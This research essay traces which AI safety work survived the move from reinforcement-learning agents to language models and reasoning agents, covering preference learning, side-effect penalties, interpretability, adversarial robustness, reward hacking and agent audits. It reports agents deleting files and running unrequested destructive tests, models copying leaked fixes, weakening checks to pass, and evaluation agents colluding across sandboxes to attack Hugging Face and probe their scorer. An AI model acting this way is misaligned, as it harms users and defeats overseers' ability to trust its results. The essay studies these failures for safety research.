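Four of the 13 entries without a counterpart are team names, and the 2025 edition may list those teams' work by topic instead. The other nine agendas, or about a fifth, seem to have disappeared within a year. This figure is too uncertain to use as a depreciation rate because the reviewers spent only an hour or two on each entry, and they make mistakes. When the 2024 edition appeared, the researcher behind "Social-instinct AGI" pointed out that it had dropped his agenda while he was still working on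 it, and the reviewers put it back. Readers also disagreed about whether OpenAI's Superalignment agenda had ended when the company dissolved the team, since similar work continued elsewhere. In 2025 a commenter from the company AE Studio reported that the titles listed as its outputs did not exist, although the links were correct.

Six of the nine missing agendas are theoretical, out of 15 theoretical entries in 2024, although two or three of them could arguably belong under the broad 2025 heading of agent foundations. This makes paradigm shifts unlikely to be the main reason agendas disappear, since theory depends less on the current kind of model than any other part of the field. If paradigm shifts were the main reason, the losses should be heaviest among agendas closest to particular systems. A more likely explanation is that few people work on each theoretical agenda, so it stops when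 one or two of them take other jobs, rather than because the work has become obsolete.

An agenda can also keep its name while its results go out of date. Red-teaming, in which researchers attack models to find their weaknesses, appears in both editions and has 57 outputs in 2025, more than any other agenda. The 2025 edition describes it as work on current frontier models, so researchers will have to repeat much of it next year.

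## From reinforcement-learning agents to pretrained language models

The history of particular pieces of work comes closer to showing what share of safety research survived than citations or lists of agendas do. Five lines of research ran from about 2016 into the era of language models: learning from human preferences, penalties for side effects, safe exploration, analysis of circuits inside neural networks, and robustness to small changes in images. They may differ in whether the problem persisted, whether the method kept working, and whether later researchers took over ideas, code, colleagues or nothing.

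### Learning from human preferences

Anyone can recognise a backflip, but it is hard to write a reward function that makes a simulated robot do one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to compare short clips instead. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learns to score the behaviour so that the scores predict the person's choices:

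P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the total scores of the two clips. Meanwhile the agent trains by ordinary reinforcement learning to earn high scores. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

People judged less than 1% of what the agents did. For an Atari game the labour cost about $36 and the computing about $25. The low price was news, because before 2017 most machine learning researchers had thought that training on human evaluations was impractical, as Christiano recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the name that stuck to the method.)

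In mid-2017 Christiano also tried the method on the recurrent language models of the time, but the prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) still used games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Researchers moved to text with larger pretrained models. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, and Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used it to train models to summarize Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* and called the result InstructGPT.

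| Study | System | Human feedback | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano and colleagues | Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 comparisons per task | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Christiano and colleagues | Seven Atari games | 5,500 comparisons per game | Mixed, from better than the true reward to stuck on the first level |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Nine Atari games | Comparisons plus expert demonstrations | Better than imitation alone in seven games, superhuman in two |
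| Ziegler and colleagues | GPT-2, writing in a given style | 5,000 comparisons | People preferred it to the original model 86% of the time |
| Ziegler and colleagues | GPT-2, writing summaries | 60,000 comparisons | Mostly copied whole sentences from the article |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Model with 1.3 billion parameters | 64,832 comparisons | Beat human-written summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger without human feedback |
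| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | Rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts | People preferred it to plain GPT-3 85% of the time |

Stiennon and colleagues gave each summary a single score instead of adding up scores over time, but they used the same formula as the 2017 paper to turn two scores into a probability. Two of that paper's six authors, Christiano and Leike, also worked on InstructGPT.

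Much of the practical detail of the 2017 work did not carry over to text. OpenAI replaced the 2017 agents' learning algorithms with a newer one, PPO. Those agents had also needed human feedback throughout training, and ones that got it only at the start sometimes learned to keep a Pong rally going forever without scoring. Ziegler and colleagues found that continuing feedback still mattered for summaries but not for style, and a year later Stiennon and colleagues switched to collecting comparisons in large batches. The text work required a lot of new infrastructure and a penalty for drifting too far from the original language model, which an agent trained from scratch does not need. Christiano had planned to finish the language version in the first half of 2018, but it came out in 2019.

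*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to train the language model directly on the comparisons, without reinforcement learning. The pairwise comparison and the formula that turns scores into choices lasted longest, and they were the parts least specific to any one kind of system.

People disagree about whether this survival did much for safety. Christiano wanted to get the simple method working so that people could move on to harder problems, and he points out that more ambitious proposals, in which AI systems help humans judge other AI systems, build on it directly. In a reply to his essay, a critic argued that the method made ChatGPT a commercial success and so did as much for AI capabilities as roughly $10 billion of investment. Christiano answered that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good dialogues. If he is right, the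 method did little harm, but its direct benefit was also smaller than its popularity suggests, and most of its safety value lies in the later work it made possible.

### What pretraining did to the problem of specifying values

Preference learning was one answer to an older worry, that it is hard to specify a goal accurately. According to *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), work on the dangers of advanced AI before 2014 focused on this problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a system that has to make a million paperclips and then stop. Because it can never be quite certain of its count, it has a reason to turn the whole planet into machinery for counting paperclips. Every patch to the goal leaves another gap, so a designer would seemingly have to write down everything people care about before switching the system on.

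Pretraining on human text removed much of that burden, but nobody had designed it to. The preference papers contain some early evidence of this. Ziegler and colleagues needed only 5,000 comparisons to teach a model a style. They suggest this is partly because a model that has learned to predict text can learn to recognise positive and negative sentiment from very few labelled examples. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although its training data were almost entirely English. Human feedback seems to have mostly selected among concepts the model already had. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, goes further and writes that models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from pretraining.

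Attempts to write out human values in full became obsolete in an unusual way, because they had never worked and developers found that they could do without them.

Pretraining gave designers a usable notion of human values before machines became powerful. A designer in 2010 had no way to put one into a machine that early, but a designer in 2023 could ask a model well short of human ability whether people would approve of some action, and use the answer in training. A serious objection is that the worry was never about understanding, and that pretraining solved a problem capable systems would have solved for themselves. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal, so a very capable system could know exactly what people meant by "a million paperclips" and not care. Having the notion early is still a real gain, although it leaves open whether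 the model's judgement holds up when a stronger system is trying to exploit it.

Understanding a request also does not ensure that a model behaves well. When Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size, so it had understood and followed the request. An Anthropic researcher judges most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" in an essay titled *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*.

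### Penalties for side effects

An agent with no idea of what people value will break a vase that is in its way if its reward doesn't penalize breaking it. "AI Safety Gridworlds" tests for this problem with a box puzzle. The shortest route to the goal earns 45 points but pushes a box into a corner, where it is stuck permanently. A slightly longer route pushes the box sideways and earns 43. A hidden safety score subtracts 10 points for leaving the box in the corner, which reduces the short route's score to 35.

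Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, set out to discourage such damage without listing everything an agent might damage. They subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

penalty = β · average over all states x of max(R₀(x) − R(x), 0).

R(x) measures how easily the agent can reach state x from its current state, R₀(x) measures how easily it could have reached x from a baseline state, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A box in a corner makes many states permanently unreachable, so the route that leaves it there scores lower than the detour once the penalty is included.

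The choice of baseline can give the agent bad incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent any change, and in one test world it takes a dish off a sushi conveyor belt so that a customer cannot eat it. If the baseline is instead the world as it would be had the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, because in the baseline world the vase breaks. Krakovna and colleagues settled on comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, and added simulated futures to catch delayed effects.

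*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) bases its penalty on goals instead of reachable states. The penalty adds up how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue each of a set of other goals. These goals can be random, and five were enough to produce cautious behaviour, presumably because the same kinds of damage interfere with most goals. The version that learned without a model of its world failed the off-switch test, because disabling the switch has little effect one step ahead but a large effect later. The versions that passed were planners with a perfect model of a tiny world.

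*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) presented a set of test worlds based on Conway's Game of Life and warned that both penalties needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) partly addressed this in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. On four SafeLife tasks, a penalty based on a single random goal let the agent do its job and avoid many side effects.

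Then the dominant systems changed. A penalty averaged over all states is easy to compute on a small grid, but nobody can list the states of a company's computer network. The problem the penalty was meant to address remains. In July 2026, users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reported that it had deleted their files. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), said this mostly happened when the model had full access to the machine with no protections. The model tried to redefine the setting that points to the user's home folder so it could make a temporary directory, and deleted the home folder by mistake. Krakovna and colleagues had used nearly the same example in 2018, when they wrote that an agent removing a computer virus should not delete files unnecessarily.

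The cause may have changed, though. The gridworld agent broke things because it had no concept that people might object, whereas by Sottiaux's account GPT-5.6 made an "honest mistake". Other cases look more like overreach. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026) describes a developer who lost a production database after the model ran destructive tests on its own initiative, and reports that OpenAI's system card for the model had already classed unauthorised destructive actions as a serious form of misalignment. A penalty for irreversible changes would apply to both mistakes and overreach, because it does not depend on why the agent acts.

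The 2026 remedies keep the idea of reversibility without the mathematics. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the actions agents can take through software tools into five classes, from reading data to irreversible effects such as sending a message to an outsider. Their program looks up each action's class and asks a human before allowing the riskier actions. Of the 536 tools in their registry, 115 are in the most severe class. A reviewer working with AI assistance agreed with only 75 of the 148 ratings he assessed, so the classification is shaky. *You’re Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested a simpler gate on agents that users had falsely accused of mistakes. The gate withheld destructive commands until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time, and it cut harmful over-corrections by about 72%. *Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) proposes that the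 filesystem itself track what agents change.

It is uncertain how much credit the 2018 work deserves for any of this. Waghmare and Sufi cite relative reachability as a precedent, and *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces its subject to the same research. But programmers have had backups, undo commands and reversible database transactions for decades, and would probably have used them anyway. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) follows the original more closely, adapting the penalty of Turner and colleagues to language-model agents by replacing its random goals with the scores of several overseers.

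*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) reused the gridworlds, presenting them as text to four language models without explaining the rules. On the box puzzle, the visible score exceeded the hidden one by 6.4 to 9.5 points, depending on the model. The largest possible deduction is 10, so every model must have put the box somewhere irretrievable in most of its attempts.

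The results are hard to interpret, however. One model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, got an excellent hidden score on the off-switch task only because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect, walked into it, and concluded when it was shut down that it had picked the object up. The models also had no way of knowing that anybody cared about the box, whereas a request to tidy a folder comes with plenty of context. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) addresses this by pairing five of the gridworlds with realistic equivalents, such as a database migration. According to *Claude Code*, a set of unofficial notes on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic runs a similar test with real coding sessions in which a model did something destructive, cutting them off just before the damage to see what happens next.

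### Safe exploration and constraints

Side-effect penalties concern what an agent does once it has learned its task. An agent that learns by trial and error can also do damage while it learns, which is harmless in a video game and expensive with a real robot. Researchers on safe exploration mostly use constrained reinforcement learning, in which the agent runs up costs as well as rewards and training looks for behaviour that

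maximises expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ c,

where the designer chooses the limit c. A common way to do this is to subtract λ times the cost from the reward, raising λ whenever the agent goes over the limit and lowering it when there is room to spare. The designer then has to say only how much harm is acceptable, and does not have to guess an exchange rate between harm and reward, as with the fixed β above.

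Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, became a standard test. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes its simulated robots, Point, Car and Doggo, which have to reach a goal without running into unsafe areas. *Conservative Agency*, by Turner and colleagues, had already identified the main limitation of constraining an agent's behavior. If the objective is wrong, an agent that obeys every constraint can still behave arbitrarily badly, because someone has to know what to constrain.

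The original problem became smaller with language models, because a model that learns by writing text or working on an isolated computer can make mistakes without affecting anyone, as long as the computer stays isolated. The mathematics was useful for a different purpose, though nothing in Safety Gym itself was. Ouyang and colleagues suggested maximising the reward model's score subject to a limit on harmful outputs, and in 2023 researchers at Peking University did so. They trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, and adjusted λ during training much as one would for a robot.

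Research on safe reinforcement learning is still active, but it remains best suited to robots and control systems. Users of commercial language agents depend more on limits outside the model. *The Agentic Blast Radius* reports that none of the GPT-5.6 deletions happened where a sandbox or an approval step was in place. Companies disclose little about how they train their models, so constrained optimisation may be more common in 2026 than published work suggests.

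### Circuits

In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, argued that researchers could read parts of a neural network almost like a wiring diagram. They studied InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Some of its neurons respond to curves, and the weights leading into them show how the network assembles a curve from short line segments. A neuron that detects cars responds most strongly when earlier neurons detect windows above and wheels below. The group called such a set of connected neurons a circuit.

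The aim carried over to language models better than the method did. In an image classifier of this type, the weight between two neurons is fixed, so a researcher can use it to see how one affects the other. In a transformer, the attention mechanism recalculates which words influence which for each text, so the weights only partly explain what the model does. Olah's new team at Anthropic had to develop separate mathematics for attention. In 2022 the team described induction heads, attention components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The same year, a group at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, explained how a small version of GPT-2 identifies which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. The explanation involved 26 attention heads.

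The idea that networks contain readable parts carried over from image models to language models, as did the practice of testing an explanation by altering the network and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Olah also moved to language models, but the work there did not need the curve detectors. His group had found image neurons that respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are also common in language models and make them harder to interpret, so later researchers developed sparse autoencoders to separate the mixed responses.

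In March 2025 Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before writing the line that leads up to it, and said its method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. At the end of that year Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to work that helps with specific safety problems. Interpretability research is still active, but its original goal of complete reverse-engineering looks further off than it did in 2020.

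### Small changes to images

In 2013 researchers reported that an image classifier could mislabel a picture after a change too small for a person to notice. Thousands of papers followed. The main defences were to train classifiers on deliberately altered images, or to prove that no change below a certain size could alter the label. Progress was slow even on this narrow problem. In 2024 the best published classifiers still mislabelled about a quarter of slightly altered images on a standard benchmark of tiny photographs.

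Both defences depend on a measure of how small a change is, and text has no good equivalent. Replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and someone who wants to misuse a chatbot can type anything, so they don't need to keep changes small. The failure is also different, because an image classifier chooses the wrong label, while a language model complies with a request it should refuse. Proofs about image classifiers therefore provide almost no evidence about whether a language model will resist manipulation. They have become a little more relevant now that many language models accept pictures.

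The most useful practice to carry over was testing a defence against an attacker who knows how it works. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested nine defences from a leading conference this way and got past seven of them, wholly or in part. In October 2025 Carlini and colleagues from several AI companies and universities applied the same standard to 12 published defences against manipulation of language models. Most of the 12 failed over 90% of the time, although the originally reported failure rates were near zero for the majority. Researchers had evidently forgotten some of what the field knew in 2018, even though the papers were there to read. Resistance to manipulation is still an open problem for language models, and prompt injection has made it more pressing for agents.

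### How much survived

The percentages below are rough judgements of how much of each line of research was still useful for language models by about 2023. Each could easily be off by 20 points. Only the gap between the top and bottom of the table deserves much confidence.

| Line of work | Did the problem persist? | Did the method still work? | What carried over | Surviving share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
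| Human preferences | Yes, and it grew | Yes, with changes | Idea, formula, people | 70% |
| Circuits | Yes | Partly, after new mathematics | Aim, concepts, people | 45% |
| Safe exploration | Weaker in training | In principle, but little used | The constrained formulation | 30% |
| Side effects | Yes, perhaps with new causes | No | Problem statement, test tasks | 25% |
| Small image changes | In a different form | Mostly not | Standards of testing, people | 15% |

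Preference learning ranks first for transfer to language models because its central idea assumes almost nothing about the system. It can be applied to any behaviour a person can observe, whether a backflip or a paragraph. Image robustness ranks last because most of its results apply only to images. Safe exploration arguably ranks above research on side effects because its equations were used unchanged in language-model training, and it would rank higher still if robots counted.

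The unweighted average is 37%. With a shift every five years, that is equivalent to smooth depreciation at d = 0.13, a little below the lower rate in the earlier examples. Weighting by effort lowers the average, because image robustness is by far the largest of the five literatures. If it makes up four fifths of the papers, the average falls to about 20% and d rises to 0.16.

The choice of cases probably pushes these figures up. People remember preference learning because it went into ChatGPT, and a list drawn up in 2017 would have included more dead ends. "AI Safety Gridworlds" contains something like such a list. For side effects alone, it discusses five ideas: measuring the distance from a world without the agent, penalising changes to the agent's expected future, limiting the agent's influence, discouraging irreversible actions, and treating the stated reward only as evidence of the true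 one. At most two of the five have clear descendants among the tools for language agents described above.

The five cases also leave out nearly all theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work full-time on the dangers of advanced AI, considers most of what he wrote before 2002 obsolete, according to Burden et al. Including such work would lower the average, but including theorems that nobody has had reason to revisit would raise it.

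Whether a line of research survived also depends on how broadly one describes it. The 2017 paper can be described as "learning from human preferences", which survived very well, or as "training simulated robots with the TRPO algorithm on two-second clips", which did not survive at all. Some errors understate survival, because ideas that became common knowledge leave few traces and a 2023 cut-off misses the return of reinforcement learning.

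## From pretrained language models to reasoning agents

The move to reasoning agents changed the underlying technology less than the move to language models had. A reasoning agent is still a pretrained language model, and the main additions from late 2024 were long runs without supervision and large-scale reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Safety research on language models therefore had a fair chance of remaining relevant, and some research on game-playing agents became useful again.

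### Training on checkable tasks

A developer gives the model a task that a program can check, such as fixing a software bug, and withholds a set of tests that the repaired software must pass. The model reads files, runs commands, edits the code and submits its repair. The tests return a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes successful kinds of attempts more likely. Nobody has to judge the result, so developers can use far more tasks than people could grade.

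*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on two models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes training in which each step covered 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts in total. Coding accounted for 68% of the tasks, and most of the rest were visual design and general tool use.

The model learns by comparing attempts at the same task. In the simplest version, attempt i gets an advantage of

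A_i = R_i − R̄,

where R_i is its reward and R̄ is the average reward of the 16 attempts. If four attempts pass, each of them gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Training strengthens whatever behaviour led to the positive numbers. An attempt that passed by copying a published fix gets the same +0.75 as one that worked the fix out.

The tasks have also become longer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that by early 2026, agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before. The limit has kept rising.

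### Reward hacking in games and chat

Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task. The best-known early example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners for points. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire repeatedly, crashed into other boats and never finished the course, yet it scored 20% more than human players on average.

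DeepMind (2020) explains the failure as badly designed reward shaping, which means paying an agent for steps on the way to a goal. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell had proved in 1999 that such payments never change the best strategy if they take the form

F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ measures how promising a state is, s and s′ are the states before and after a move, and γ is the discount on future rewards. With γ close to 1, a boat that circles back to its starting point collects almost nothing extra. The CoastRunners targets paid out on every circuit. The theorem is as true now as it was in 1999, but it helps less with reasoning agents, because their reward mostly arrives once, at the end, when the tests run.

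*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) treats reward hacking as a general problem with several causes. An agent may be able to observe only part of what it should achieve, so a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes. A measure that normally tracks success may stop tracking it once an agent optimises it hard. An agent with enough freedom could also interfere with the process that computes its reward. The paper predicts that reward hacking will become more common as agents and their environments grow more complex.

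Two years later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguished reward gaming, in which an agent exploits errors in its reward, from reward tampering, in which it bypasses or changes the process that produces the reward. It called gaming "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling", the approach behind learning from human preferences.

In the chat-model years the problem shrank to something that mostly affected writing. A model could produce text that scored very highly with the reward model and badly with people, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this at OpenAI in 2022. They used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained against smaller copies of it. True quality followed

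quality = d · (α − β · ln d),

where d measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point, and α and β depend on the reward model. Quality rises at first, peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and then falls, while the score from the small reward model keeps rising for longer. Developers could keep most of the benefit by stopping early or penalising drift. With a workable remedy and rather mild consequences, the problem got less attention than it had in the game-playing years.

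The formula is now less useful because it describes gradual drift against a learned reward model, whereas an agent that finds a leaked answer gets full marks immediately. It may still apply where developers use models as graders, as Xiaomi did for visual design.

### The return of reward hacking

Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek provide evidence that training on checkable tasks encourages reward hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by training V3 with reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. The comparison covers only one pair of models under one test protocol, but it is cleaner than most because the two share their pretraining.

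*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,810 successful runs on five benchmarks to see how the agents had succeeded. It counted a violation as confirmed only when a run showed a concrete way around the task, evidence of intent and an effect on the grade. The table gives the share of tasks with a violation on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of repair tasks from real software projects.

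| Developer | Earlier model | Peak | Latest model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The rates cover only tasks that the models passed. A model that stops cheating often fails the task, which removes that task from the count, but this explains only about seven points of the drop from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the improvement to better alignment, because the runs differed in whether agents could access the internet or the project's later history. In most violations, the agent copied a solution that someone had left accessible.

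Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating*, gave eight models 20 hard tasks from large open-source projects and removed the leaked answers by blocking the network and deleting all later versions of the code. Nearly every model still searched for the answer on some tasks, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. A search could start in the project's history and end with a scan of the whole disk. The only two tasks where no model searched were trivial, such as correcting an email address in a copyright notice. Gui concludes that the models learned the habit in training environments that leaked answers, and kept it where nothing leaked. His count of these searches probably includes some ordinary work, since engineers also look around the disk, and he acknowledges this for one task about a failed build.

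His baseline, Claude Opus 4.8, made no attempts. But Luo and colleagues cite an audit by the coding company Cursor in which the same model looked up the published fix in 57% of 731 runs. Their own rate for the model is 1.5% on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The tasks, permissions and definitions all differed, so a model's hacking rate in one setting is of little use for predicting what it will do in another, and even less for predicting what its successor will do.

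The most serious case happened during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026. Tens of thousands of agents worked in separate sandboxes on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can exploit software flaws. Some were given impossible tasks by mistake. Agents with these tasks found a way to communicate, and roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

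For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI investigating why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. The agents already had a way to produce the correct answers, but their reasoning shows that they wrongly expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained them. Their main aim in the attack was to learn how the scorer worked, and stealing answer keys was secondary.

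The boat agent had no concept of its reward function as something a person had written. The ExploitGym agents treated the scorer as software that they could study and perhaps alter. This is reward tampering as the 2018 agenda defined it, eight years before researchers had a case on this scale.

Some modern models also fail the original test. "AI Safety Gridworlds" has its own boat race, a small circuit with arrow tiles that give a reward when the agent enters them in the right direction. Stepping back and forth over one tile earns as much as completing laps. In Çağatan and Zhao's text version, GPT-5-mini fell into a two-cell loop and stayed in it even after writing in its reasoning that it was oscillating. The loop earned only 9 of about 50 visible points, so it did poorly on the visible reward too. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and scored near the maximum on the hidden reward. When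 Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the visible reward, the gap between visible and hidden reward widened, and neither using a larger model nor encouraging more exploration closed it.

### Remedies from 2016

In its note on the boat race, OpenAI suggested having agents learn from human demonstrations, giving them human feedback, and training them on many games so that they acquire a kind of common sense. Language models have had all three, through pretraining on human text, preference learning, and training on an enormous range of subjects. A current model would identify finishing as the point of a boat race, but it may still cheat when training has rewarded passing tests.

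*Concrete Problems* instead proposed remedies aimed at the reward and the setup around it. Several closely resemble what developers did ten years later.

| Proposal in *Concrete Problems* | Counterpart in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| A reward function that acts as an agent and searches for cases where the score is wrong | Xiaomi's "hack agent", which probes training environments for leaks |
| Careful engineering, including a sandbox around the agent | Environments without later code, leftover build files or network access |
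| Several rewards at once | Test results combined with scores for the quality of the solution and the conduct of the agent |
| Trip wires, or planted weaknesses that reveal a cheat | ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and only a cheat can pass |

Xiaomi's engineers ran the hack agent, fixed the exploits it found and ran it again, until it found no more in any environment. It uncovered many exploits that the engineers had not seen during training. A different model then graded attempts as training went on and set the reward for confirmed cheats to zero. If one of the four passes out of 16 in the earlier example is a cheat, its advantage falls from +0.75 to −0.19, so training discourages it. The advantage of the three honest passes rises to +0.81.

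The combined rewards also helped with subtler gaming. Under pressure to pass tests, models that Xiaomi trained without the extra grading hid errors and weakened checks in the code, while models trained with it tended to write smaller fixes that stayed within the request.

Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts throughout Xiaomi's final training run. But the smaller of Xiaomi's two models, one of eight that Gui tested, searched for answers on at least four of his 20 tasks. The results are compatible because Xiaomi counted attempts that depended on a leaked answer, while Gui counted searches that could not succeed. Clean environments seem to have done more to stop cheating from succeeding than to remove the models' tendency to try it.

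One of Xiaomi's remedies requires a model that can read and criticise its own reasoning, which no agent could do in 2016. The engineers collected cases in which the model had reasoned its way into cheating, had it reflect on the mistake and continue honestly, and trained it on the corrected versions before reinforcement learning began.

It is hard to tell how much of this anyone took from the earlier literature. *Concrete Problems* itself borrowed sandboxes from computer security, and engineers who found cheating in their training data would have cleaned it up without reading any safety research. Other proposals on the 2016 list have no obvious counterpart. Capping the reward, for example, does nothing when a test gives a reward of either 1 or 0. On the rough scale used for the five older lines of work, 60% seems a fair estimate of how much reward hacking research survived, because the definitions,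 the list of causes and several remedies lasted, but the particular environments and learning algorithms did not.

### From grading replies to auditing runs

Safety tests for chat models mostly scored single replies. HarmBench, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues released in early 2024, is typical. It has 510 harmful requests, a collection of methods for disguising them, and a classifier that labels whether each reply complies. A model's score is the percentage of its replies that comply, and anyone with access to the model can reproduce it in a day or so.

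Such a percentage is a poor guide to how an agent will behave. Suppose each action a model takes has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. The chance of at least one harmful action is 1% over ten actions and 63% over 1,000. Real errors are not independent, so the exact figures will differ, but the chance still rises with the length of the run. An agent can also do damage through a series of actions that each look harmless to a classifier reading them one at a time.

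People working on agents in 2024 could see the shift to reasoning agents coming, and some replacement benchmarks were ready before it happened. AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich released that year, puts an agent in a simulated office with email, banking and other tools, and exposes it to prompt injections. It records whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. AgentHarm, from the same year, tests agents on 110 malicious multi-step tasks. To score, a model must both comply with the request and carry out the task competently.

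Newer tests also become less useful. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that coding agents produce more code than developers can review, which leaves the test suite as the only check. Its 30 programming tasks range from a small parser to an entire operating-system kernel. Agents see tests that exercise each feature alone, while hidden tests combine the features as a user would. Every leading agent passes nearly all the visible tests but does worse on the hidden ones, and the gap is larger for smaller models.

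Luo and colleagues respond by auditing how an agent passed as well as whether it did. A program scans each successful run for suspicious signs, a language model judges the run, and a second model argues against the verdict. If the two models disagree, a third decides. Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs by hand and agreed on 31 when choosing among legitimate, undeserved and dishonest passes. The automatic procedure matched their labels on all 31, though these were the easy cases because the researchers had already agreed on them.

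Repairs need the same care. In one case, replaying the old run confirmed that a repair had blocked the route an agent had used to reach the protected answer, but in seven new attempts, one agent reached the same material by another route. Luo and colleagues therefore run new agents on every repaired task and audit them again. They say that their findings about any one generation of models expire, while the auditing structure has carried over completely so far. The same would be true of most of the field's measurements. A benchmark score from 2025 is now mainly of historical interest, but a good procedure for producing such scores can last for years.

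Sometimes an evaluation itself causes an incident, which researchers then have to investigate much like an accident. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR called for independent inquiries. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether a particular reinforcement-learning run had reinforced the behaviour. METR expects that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, whereas in 2023 someone could judge a chat model's refusals in an afternoon.

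Single-reply tests still matter for the many people who use models as chatbots, and agent tests reuse some of their methods, notably having a language model act as the judge. The prompt collections and scores from single-reply tests lost most of their value for judging agents. A reasonable guess is that 35% to 40% of this work remains useful, mostly the methods.

### Written reasoning

Reasoning agents write out intermediate steps in ordinary language before they act, and a person or another model can read these steps to find out what the system is doing. The game-playing agents of 2017 offered nothing comparable, and early chat models mostly answered immediately.

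Agents' written reasoning has already proved useful. The ExploitGym agents wrote down their reasons, so Wijk and colleagues could say that the agents cared more about the scorer than about answer keys. Agents that wanted to alter the record of their actions showed no particular interest in altering their reasoning. Gui used a model's written reasoning to show that it suspected it was in a benchmark and kept searching for the answer.

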